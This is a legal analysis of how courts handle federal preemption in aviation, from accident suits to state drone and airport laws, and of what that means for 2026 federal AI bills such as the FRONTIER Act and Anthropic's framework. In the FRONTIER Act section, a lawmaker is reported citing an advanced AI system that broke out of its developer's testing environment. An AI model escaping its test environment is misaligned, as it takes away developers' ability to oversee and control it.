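On the other side, the Aviation Act gives injured people no federal right to damages, so if a certificate proved due care, most people hurt by a bad design would recover nothing. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a medical device case, the Supreme Court warned against the "perverse effect" of giving complete immunity to an industry that Congress thought needed stricter regulation. Lycoming's lawyers said people could still sue over a failure to report defects, but conceded that only a "percentage" of claims would remain.

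The carburetor also shows that federal review is limited by what the FAA knows when it issues a certificate. Lycoming received its certificate in 1966. The FAA learned of the loose screws from later reports, and in 2004 changing the attachment was still only a suggestion. A lawsuit can make a manufacturer pay for a defect that emerged after approval, even if the regulator never ordered a design change.

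Congress could settle the question. In *Executive Jet Aviation v. Cleveland* (1972), the Supreme Court said in passing that state tort law applied to aviation accidents and that uniform federal rules would require legislation. A 1992 bill would have preempted state claims against makers of small planes and set federal rules for suits against them, but Congress did not pass it. In 1994 Congress enacted the 18-year time limit instead, and the House report said that until the limit expired, state law would "continue to govern fully".

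## State statutes and local rules on airports, airlines and drones

In the accident cases, courts decide whose standard a jury should apply after someone is hurt. State statutes and city ordinances impose duties on airlines, airports and pilots before anything has gone wrong. An airline that loses a negligence suit can pay the damages and go on flying as before, but an airline subject to a state licensing law must comply on every flight into the state, and if it doesn't, it may have to pay a fine or stop the activity altogether.

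The Aviation Act's savings clause does little to protect these rules. It preserves other "remedies", such as an injured person's right to sue, but a state's power to license an airline's drinks service is not a remedy. A court can therefore let juries apply state law after a crash and still strike down a state statute about air safety. The Tenth Circuit allowed a state design claim in *Cleveland*, then seventeen years later struck down a state statute in the case over New Mexico's liquor law.

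### Alcohol on flights to Albuquerque

In the Tenth Circuit's *US Airways, Inc. v. O'Donnell* (2010), New Mexico defended the license and server training it had demanded from the airline after the fatal road accident. The FAA had investigated the Phoenix-to-Albuquerque flight and taken no action against US Airways. The airline did not buy or store alcohol in New Mexico, and its drinks carts never left the plane there.

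The trial judge ruled for the state, reasoning that Congress wanted exclusive federal rules only for the physical and mechanical operation of aircraft, which does not include serving drinks. The Tenth Circuit disagreed, partly because the FAA had regulated alcohol service as a safety matter since 1960. The FAA's rule forbids airlines to serve anyone who appears intoxicated. When the agency wrote it, it considered whether a complete ban on alcohol would be safer, but worried that passengers would then drink too much before boarding. Other federal rules cover the training of flight attendants, who need an FAA certificate.

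New Mexico's best argument was that its rules were meant to prevent drunk driving after the flight. The FAA itself had said in 1960 that it was responsible only for air safety and "not for the social or moral aspects" of drinking. But the rules would have changed how crews trained and what they did in the cabin, which made the rules hard to treat as road safety measures.

The ruling also greatly weakened *Cleveland*. The Tenth Circuit said *Cleveland* dealt only with "state tort remedies" and relied partly on the savings clause, whereas New Mexico was imposing "substantive requirements". It added that later Supreme Court decisions, including *Geier*, had undermined *Cleveland*'s inference from the 1978 airline clause. The court also refused to apply the presumption against preemption, because federal interests had long dominated aviation safety. *Cleveland* still protected some injury claims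 afterward, but in *Bradshaw* the same court applied a federal standard of care even to an injury claim.

New Mexico's one remaining argument was that the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, gives states special authority over alcohol. The Tenth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to weigh the state's interest, and how well its rules served that interest, against the federal interest in air safety. A state regulating drones or AI models has no comparable amendment to invoke.

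### Drug tests for pilots

The First Circuit's *French v. Pan Am Express* (1989) concerned a state law written for employers in general. In September 1987, police in Warwick, Rhode Island, told Pan Am Express that one of its pilots, Timothy French, might have used marijuana while off duty. The airline ordered him to take a urine test and fired him when he refused. Rhode Island law allowed such tests only if the employer had specific reasons to believe that drug use was impairing the employee's work, and only together with a rehabilitation program.

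French brought a private lawsuit for damages and his job back, but he was trying to enforce a statute that set in advance when the airline could test a pilot. An employer that broke it could face a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in jail. The case shows why a court has to ask whether the duty behind a claim dictates how an airline runs its flights, as well as whether the plaintiff wants money.

The First Circuit held that federal law occupied "the field of pilot regulation related to air safety". Congress had made the Secretary of Transportation responsible for deciding who was qualified and physically fit to fly, and federal rules already covered drug dependency and use by crews. The court thought Congress could not have wanted a pilot flying from Providence to Baltimore and Miami to face testing in Maryland but not in Rhode Island or Florida. French argued that the state's requirement of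 reasonable grounds for testing resembled the federal rules, but the court answered that the resemblance made no difference in a preempted field.

The federal rules the First Circuit cited banned flying under the influence of drugs and let the FAA obtain certain test results, but they did not specify when an airline could test its own pilots. Rhode Island could plausibly have claimed to be filling that gap. The court relied instead on the breadth of the federal duty to decide who may fly, much as the *Burbank* majority had considered the powers Congress gave the FAA as well as the rules the agency had written.

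The FAA soon filled this gap. Starting in 1988, it issued detailed regulations on which tests airlines must carry out and how they must select employees for them, as the Fifth Circuit recounted in a later drug-testing case. The court decided that case on express preemption, so courts no longer have to infer preemption. The ruling against French was also narrow in a way that matters for general laws. It stopped Rhode Island from applying its statute to airline pilots on interstate routes but did not affect other workers.

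### Seaplanes and wetlands

States have had more success with rules about land. Federal control of airports came later than control of flight and has never been as complete. The National Academies' *Legal Issues Concerning the Safety and Security of General Aviation Airports* (2025) traces this history to 1926, when Congress gave the federal government only an advisory role over airports. Congress did not authorize federal certification of airports with commercial service until 1970.

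Lake Angelus, Michigan, a community of about 140 homes around a small lake, banned aircraft from landing on its land, water or ice. In August 1991, Robert Gustafson landed a seaplane on the lake and tied it up at his house, and a police officer warned him not to do it again. A federal judge held that *Burbank* made the ban unenforceable.

In *Gustafson v. City of Lake Angelus* (1996), the Sixth Circuit reversed that part of the judgment. It distinguished regulating aircraft in flight from deciding where they may land. The FAA had rules on how seaplanes should avoid boats, but none on which lakes they could use. Its regulation on proposed airports described the agency's findings as advisory and required the developer to comply with local law. The court concluded that landing sites were mostly a local matter and that the city was regulating the surface of its water.

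The ban survived because the Sixth Circuit found no federal rules on seaplane landing sites, even though the city council's reasons for the ban included noise and danger, the two subjects on which federal control of aviation is strongest. The same court had earlier upheld judgments against two cities that tried to regulate planes overhead. Audubon Park, next to Louisville's airport, had made it unlawful to fly over the city (*American Airlines, Inc. v. City of Audubon Park*, 1969). Blue Ash, Ohio, had prescribed the course aircraft must take after takeoff (Sixth Circuit, 1980).

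Michigan's aeronautics commission later tried to override the seaplane ban, and federal law did not help it either. A state appeals court held that the commission had no such power under Michigan law, according to the Michigan Municipal League's *City of Lake Angelus v Michigan Aeronautics Commission*.

In the Second Circuit case *Goodspeed Airport LLC v. East Haddam Inland Wetlands* (2011), a small private airport in Connecticut wanted to cut down trees on its property, including some in protected wetlands, where it needed a permit from a town commission. The trees were obstructions under an FAA regulation because they rose above an imaginary bowl-shaped surface around the runway. The airport argued that federal law therefore exempted it from the permit process.

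The Second Circuit held for the first time that Congress had occupied the entire field of air safety, but it ruled that the airport still had to ask permission under Connecticut's wetlands laws before cutting the trees. The court explained that a state law enters the field if its purpose or actual effect is to regulate air safety. The wetlands laws did not mention aviation, and they did not forbid the airport to cut the trees. The FAA had not licensed the airport. When the trial judge asked about the trees, the federal government replied that it doubted it had authority to order their removal.

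The judges did not decide what would happen if the FAA declared the trees a hazard and ordered the airport to cut them, but a dispute at another Connecticut airport suggests the answer. The federal government had approved, funded and required safety areas at the ends of the runway at Tweed-New Haven Airport. In *Tweed-New Haven Airport Authority v. Town of East Haven* (2008), the federal district court in Connecticut held that the town could not use its permits to block the project. The defendants included the town's wetlands commission as well as its zoning and flood boards. So a general environmental law that applies when an airport cuts trees for its own reasons can be preempted when the airport is carrying out a federal requirement.

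### Drones under a 1958 statute

The drone cases show how courts apply the Aviation Act to a machine that ordinary people could not buy until long after Congress passed it. Newton, Massachusetts, adopted a drone ordinance in December 2016, partly to protect privacy. Owners had to register their drones with the city and keep them in sight. They needed the property owner's permission to fly below 400 feet over private property, and they needed permission to fly at any height over public property.

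Michael Singer, a doctor, challenged those four rules, and Judge William Young of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down all of them in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017). Greenberg and Long's *Local Drone Law Preempted in first of its kind ruling* (2017) says this was the first time a federal court had overturned a local drone ordinance. The city's registration rule failed because the FAA meant to be the only registration authority. The city's ban on flying below 400 feet failed because the FAA already kept drones below that height, so the two rules together amounted to a total ban, as The National Law Review's *Local Drone Laws They May Be Free Fallin* explained.

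The ruling rested on conflict preemption, as Steptoe's *Federal District Court Finds Challenged Portions of City Drone Ordinance to Be* pointed out, so it did not prevent cities from regulating drones in other ways. Newton appealed but then withdrew the appeal, according to Rupprecht Law's *Michael Singer v. City of Newton*, so no higher court reviewed Young's reasoning.

Texas did better in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024). Its statute restricts using drones to photograph people or private property for surveillance and forbids flying them below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries. Journalists challenged the law mainly on free-speech grounds but also argued that federal law preempted it. The Fifth Circuit rejected both arguments, reasoning on preemption that federal drone law leaves room for state rules, especially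 on privacy and critical infrastructure.

Texas and Newton both restricted drone flight below 400 feet. Newton's restriction covered all private property in the city, which left operators almost nowhere to fly, while Texas protected particular sites. This difference makes the results easier to reconcile, but a ban on flying over a prison is still a rule about where aircraft may fly, and a court that treated the whole airspace as a preempted field would have had trouble upholding such a ban.

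The FAA's position is closer to the Fifth Circuit's. In a fact sheet updated in July 2023, the agency said that states and cities may not regulate drones for aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace, but generally may regulate them for other purposes, such as privacy and land use. Courts do not have to adopt that view, and a city might call a safety rule a privacy rule to avoid preemption. The wetlands case offers one safeguard against such mislabeling, because the Second Circuit looked at a law's effect as well as its purpose.

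### Pollution near Seattle's airport

*Codoni v. Port of Seattle* tests whether damages can amount to regulation. People living near Seattle-Tacoma International Airport sued the port, Delta and Alaska Air Group over pollutants from aircraft. They claimed negligence, battery, trespass and public nuisance, and asked for the cost of cleaning up their property. Judge Jamal Whitehead refused to dismiss the case. The defendants' appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still pending in August 2025.

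The appeal is about express preemption. The 1978 clause protects airline routes and services from state law, and a section of the Clean Air Act bars states from enforcing aircraft emissions standards that differ from the federal ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief for Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2025), which supports the defendants, argues that the two provisions together leave the residents no valid claim, because an airline could reduce emissions by altering its aircraft, which the Clean Air Act puts beyond state control, or by changing its flights, which the 1978 clause protects. Whitehead thought there might be other ways to control emissions and wanted to see the evidence first. The residents suggested reducing the pollution on their own land.

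The Chamber replied that if this meant paying for the cleanup, airlines could avoid liability only by accepting it. That reply assumes that a state regulates whatever it makes a company pay for. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court required an airport's owner to compensate a neighbor for low flights without giving the neighbor any control over them, though the right to that payment came from the Constitution. The Chamber's argument would be much stronger against an order to reroute planes. However, the words "related to" in the 1978 clause are broad, and an appeals court could decide the case on them without addressing field preemption.

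### Where the line falls

The table sets out the cases on statutes and local rules. The second column gives the subject that the challenger claimed for federal law.

| State or local rule | Claimed federal subject | Result | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on drug tests, applied to airline pilots | Pilot qualifications and air safety | Preempted | *French* (1989) |
| Liquor license and server training for airlines | Aviation safety | Preempted, subject to the Twenty-first Amendment | *O'Donnell* (2010) |
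| Local permits for runway safety areas | Air safety | Preempted | *Tweed v. East Haven* (2008) |
| Ban on seaplane landings | Airspace and aircraft operations | Stands | *Gustafson* (1996) |
| Permit to cut trees in wetlands | Air safety | Stands | *Goodspeed* (2011) |
| City drone registration and flight limits | Drone registration and airspace | Preempted | *Singer* (2017) |
| State limits on drone photography and on flights over sensitive sites | Drone regulation | Stands | *McCraw* (2024) |

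These results suggest that courts usually strike down state rules on flight, crews and the facilities that safe flight depends on, but often uphold rules on land use, privacy and general conduct. Curfews fit the same pattern, since a city cannot impose one as a regulator but an airport's owner sometimes can.

However, the subject a statute names does not determine whether it is preempted. New Mexico's liquor law and Rhode Island's drug-testing law covered many kinds of business, and both were preempted as applied to airline crews. Texas, by contrast, may keep drones away from a refinery even though that restricts flight. *Second Circuit Deepens Split with Third Circuit Over Aviation Safety Field Preemption* (Smith and Gallagher 2019), from the law firm Wiggin and Dana, describes the distinction in Connecticut's cases as one between laws that directly affect air safety and neutral laws whose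 effect on it is incidental, wording that comes from the trial judge in the wetlands case. This distinction works well for a permit to cut trees, but less well for a law that regulates the ground and thereby determines which aircraft can take off from it.

### The New Haven runway

Tweed-New Haven Airport serves an area of more than a million people, but its main runway was only 5,600 feet long, the thirteenth shortest among 348 airports with commercial service. The one airline still flying there had to leave four to nine seats empty, depending on the weather, because a full plane would have been too heavy to take off safely. The airport approached about ten other airlines but attracted none. In 2002, the FAA and Connecticut approved a plan that included extending the runway to as much as 7,200 feet, but in 2009 the state legislature passed a statute fixing the runway at its existing length.

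On its face, this was a land-use law that limited the length of an airport's runway and imposed no rules on pilots or airlines. A trial judge upheld it, but the Second Circuit reversed in *Tweed-New Haven Airport Authority v. Tong* (2019), holding that the statute fell "well within" the preempted field. The state had conceded that a runway's length directly affects how much weight and how many passengers a plane can safely carry. The statute also kept out the modern jets that airlines use across the country, and it allowed no exceptions.

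Connecticut argued that nothing in federal law required a longer runway, so the airport could obey both the state and the FAA. That would have been a good answer to a claim of conflict preemption, but the Second Circuit said it was applying field preemption, under which the only question was whether the state had entered the field. The state asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (Miles 2020, *Tweed-New Haven Airport Runway Litigation and CGS § 15-120j*), but the ruling stood.

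The court's account of safety is open to question, because nobody showed that planes were taking off from New Haven overweight. Airlines followed the safety rules by carrying fewer people or not flying there, so the statute mostly reduced air service. The better explanation for the result is that Connecticut had in effect decided which aircraft could use an airport that the FAA certified and whose layout the FAA controlled. Federal approval of the plan also mattered, although the court did not treat it as essential.

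That explanation also distinguishes the case from *Gustafson*, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with it. A ban on all seaplanes restricts which aircraft can land even more than a short runway does. But the FAA had no plan for Lake Angelus and no rules about where seaplanes should land, whereas it had been closely involved in New Haven for years. The Second Circuit noted that preemption is less likely at small airports that the FAA barely oversees. A town can therefore sometimes refuse aircraft altogether, even though a state cannot limit their size at an airport in the federal system.

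Who made the decision also mattered. No federal rule required the city of New Haven, which owned the airport, or the airport authority to build a longer runway. They could have chosen to leave it at 5,600 feet, but Connecticut could not order them to.

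## Proposals for an FAA-style AI agency and what they say about state law

The Aviation Act has no general clause on state safety law, but most of the 2026 AI proposals address state law. They differ in how much they would leave to judges.

### Anthropic's proposal

When Amodei proposed the FAA as a model, he compared frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. The essay's section on regulation takes no position on preemption. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, details the proposal. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

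These developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator to read their unredacted risk reports, examine their most capable models and publish a review. Amodei would let either a government agency or government-authorized private organizations do this work.

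The framework resembles the FAA less than the essay suggests. Under the enforcement option Anthropic describes, a developer could release a model without getting anything like a type certificate. The agency would look for specific violations, such as missing reports, an evaluator with a conflict of interest or too little access, or a finding that the deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. It could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on this power, such as making the agency go to court for these remedies or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

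That last limit would weaken a developer's claim of conflict preemption. In *Sikkelee*, the Third Circuit gave weight to type certificates because the FAA makes the final decision. An agency that could not judge risk for itself would make few decisions that a state jury could contradict.

Anthropic thinks Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework. Even then, preemption should cover only the functions Congress "has expressly chosen to occupy", such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting. Outside those functions, Anthropic wants no field preemption or other implied preemption, and people could still sue under state statutes and common law. Courts should resolve ambiguity in favor of the states. Complying with federal law would give a developer no immunity, safe harbor or presumption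 against liability. In the summary that accompanied Amodei's essay, Anthropic gave child safety and consumer protection as examples of subjects to leave to the states.

A statute with that wording would settle most of the questions aviation law left open. A court could not infer a broad preempted field from the agency's powers, as the majority did in *Burbank*, or treat federal approval as proof of due care, as Judge Brann did with Lycoming's type certificate. But the wording does not fully settle the issue in *Abdullah*. Suppose a victim of an attack sues a developer for carelessly testing its model for biological risks. Catastrophic-risk testing is one of the functions Congress would occupy, and Anthropic's proposal protects common-law claims only outside those functions. The developer could therefore argue that the jury must use a federal standard of care. Congress would need to add a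 sentence to keep state negligence standards for testing.

Anthropic's wording would also have no effect unless Congress enacted it. If Congress copied the FAA's powers but left out the passage on state law, a court could learn very little from the company's recommendations about what Congress intended.

### Earlier bills and rival plans

Senators proposed mandatory federal testing before Amodei did. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers who use more than a set amount of computing power submit their models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have had 90 days to set up a program of standardized and classified tests, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*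 (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

OpenAI published its own blueprint in June 2026. It would create a federal evaluator with no power to block a model and preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. It would give the federal government less power than Anthropic's plan would, while taking more from the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected mainly to the timing. OpenAI's plan depends on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Congress can preempt state law on the day a statute takes effect, but putting these in place will take years, and in the meantime there might be no working rules at either the federal or state level.

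Anthropic only partly avoids this problem. It acknowledges that there is no mature system of independent evaluators, and it would keep state law in force until Congress enacts a strong federal regime. But Congress could enact such a regime well before anyone is ready to carry it out.

Two other approaches rely less on government power. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary review, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental step. Neither would give a developer much of a preemption argument, because voluntary review imposes no federal duty that a state rule could contradict, and a private body's standards are not federal law unless Congress gives them that status.

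### Objections to an AI licensing agency

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in October 2025. He accused the company of spreading fear to seek regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

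Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly address this objection by exempting small companies. But a challenger that grew past them would have to pay for evaluators and security programs that an established company could more easily afford. The objection applies less well to Anthropic's position on state law, which would leave the company itself exposed to state statutes and lawsuits.

Critics of licensing also doubt that regulators know enough to set good rules. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, and thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He argues that the risks are now clear enough to regulate, and his main example is the ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. That is good evidence about cyber risk but weaker evidence about loss of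 control, for which evaluation methods are much less developed. Badly designed federal rules would also do more harm if Congress had preempted the state alternatives.

The Trump administration wanted lighter regulation. In March 2026 it released a legislative framework that asked Congress for a uniform national approach. The framework did not itself change the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). A month earlier, the administration had told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

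### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over what happens after a developer deploys a model. The draft's main federal duties on transparency and verification would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

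"Development" is a broad word. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would reach a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Neither law has much to do with catastrophes. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

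The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills. On July 23 they introduced the frontier safety provisions in the U.S. House as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

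The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license outside verifiers. Larger developers would have more duties, and each group in the table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
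| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the safety reports and to sue for the federal penalties.

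The licensed verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer might use this balancing test to argue against stricter state rules, because the Supreme Court in *Burbank* relied partly on the FAA's duty to balance safety against efficiency and the protection of people on the ground.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This could become a problem if the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls over time, which Anthropic expects may happen.

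The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require federal approval before release. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

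This power is closer to an FAA airworthiness directive than to a type certificate. A developer sued under state law would have no official finding that its model was safe. It could show a jury a favorable report from its verifier, but that would be the opinion of a private organization the developer had hired.

### Section 9 and the states

Section 9(b) of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

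The word "new" is puzzling because those laws already existed. If it means obligations that states impose after the federal law passes, the clause would not cover the laws it mainly targets. The sponsors seem to mean obligations beyond the federal ones. The phrase "adopt or enforce" supports that reading, since a state enforces laws it already has.

The clause may also be too broad. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, although the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers. Its description of incident reporting includes a "material failure of a safety mitigation", without requiring that the failure involve catastrophic risk. If a state required makers of hospital software to report failures of a safeguard in a diagnostic model, those companies could argue that section 9(b) bars the state's rule, even though they might have no duties under the federal law. The state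 would answer that the heading of that part refers to "frontier AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned that the drafting could extend preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers.

ARI's other main objection is that preemption would begin immediately, while the federal system would take years to build. Large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. The rules for licensing verifiers could take 180 days, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one. Even if everything went to schedule, the gap could last about a year and a half.

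Section 9 also has no expiration date. The three-year limit was in the June draft, but people still associate it with the later bill. At a panel on December 1, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticized the FRONTIER Act's preemption by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection is stronger against a clause with no time limit.

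The savings clause, section 9(c), preserves four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for those who deploy or use AI, unless they impose duties on developers over how they build, test or release models
- laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI

Ordinary negligence law should qualify as generally applicable. But the clause does not mention remedies or common-law claims. Unlike Anthropic's framework, it also does not prevent a developer from using compliance with federal rules as a defense. So a developer could argue, as the airlines have, that a jury must apply a federal standard of care.

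Another part of the bill supports the argument that injured people can sue developers. Section 5(q) gives licensed verifiers immunity from federal and state suits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Section 9 contains no similar bar on suits against developers, though the drafters evidently knew how to write one.

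The bill also does not fully settle who may stop a model. Federal officials, including the President, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency power in section 8, but that limit does not apply to states. A state licensing system would probably be preempted, because section 9 treats any required approval before release as part of auditing. A state ban on releasing models with a certain dangerous ability may not be preempted, because it does not concern transparency, audits or incident reports.

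Courts would then have to consider implied preemption. The developer could rely on *Burbank* and the Secretary's power to suspend models, and the state could rely on *Lake Aircraft* and the short list of subjects in section 9. So even a bill with a detailed preemption clause could lead to the same arguments as in aviation cases.

### Floor preemption and the bill's prospects

On November 19, Trahan released a new summary in which section 9(b) would change to floor preemption, meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

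The change could save the state laws that the July version was written to displace, and it would avoid the dispute in aviation over whether "minimum standards" leaves room for stricter state duties. The July version also calls its federal rules "minimum requirements," but section 9(b) would stop states from adding to them.

Under a federal floor, it is not always obvious which law is more protective. The federal bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Suppose a state gave them 15 days but required reports of many more kinds of incident. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or compared the deadline and the coverage separately. Trahan's bill would work better if it specified which comparison to make.

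The technology industry would get less from a floor than from the July text. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Its head, Matt Schruers, argued at the December panel that differing state rules are especially costly for small companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections and rely on ordinary conflict preemption where state and federal law directly clash. His approach would give companies a more uniform standard only if states saw little reason to go further.

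The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. The House had referred it to two committees on the day the sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Trahan's version now has a better chance than the July text of becoming the starting point.

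### Preemption without a new statute

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws.

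An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that an existing federal statute or the Constitution overrides the state's law. Its first case was against Colorado's AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, called this the task force's first win because the state agreed to pause enforcement and the court then blocked enforcement. But Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on the suits (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), so the case did not settle any question about preemption.

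On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, went further by asking for comments on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

The FTC's wording describes conflict preemption, which a court could find with or without the policy statement. A federal agency can preempt state law through binding regulations if Congress has given it the necessary power, but a policy statement mainly announces the agency's own view. In *Sikkelee*, the Third Circuit followed the FAA's view only where it found the reasoning persuasive. The FTC would have a harder time persuading a court than the FAA, because it does not certify AI models and has no system of detailed safety rules for them.

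The table compares the main measures on testing, blocking and state law.

| Measure | Who tests | Power to block release | Preemption | What states keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developers and independent evaluators, or a government agency | Several options, including a ban on further releases and limits on models in use | Only functions Congress "has expressly chosen to occupy", and only under a strong federal law | Everything else, including common-law claims |
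| June draft | Developers and independent verifiers | Civil penalties for violations | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, for three years | General laws and rules on activity at or after deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, auditors and licensed verifiers | No approval needed; emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk | July: "new substantive obligations" in three areas, with no time limit. November: only less protective laws | General laws, rules on deployers and users, protection of minors, state procurement |
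| Executive Order 14365 and FTC statement | Nobody | None | Lawsuits against state laws, and the FTC's claim of implied preemption | Their laws, unless a court rules against them |

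## Aviation and nuclear power compared as precedents for AI

Nuclear power is a firmer precedent for field preemption than aviation. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in aviation only once, in a case about noise, and lower courts extended that ruling to safety. For nuclear power, the Court itself held that federal law occupies the field of safety, though it left states with more power than that holding suggests.

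### California's ban on new reactors

Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and in the 1970s the United States had no permanent place to put it. In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method of disposal. Two utilities sued, and the federal government supported them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

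The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when the Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run reactors under federal licenses. Only a federal commission, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could license anyone to possess or use nuclear materials. But Congress left the states to decide whether a region needed a plant or could afford one, because they had regulated electricity for decades. A 1959 amendment preserved state authority to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

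The Court concluded that the federal government "has occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", except for limited powers that Congress had expressly given the states. Minnesota had already lost a case over its limits on radioactive discharges from nuclear plants, and a California ban based on safety would also have failed.

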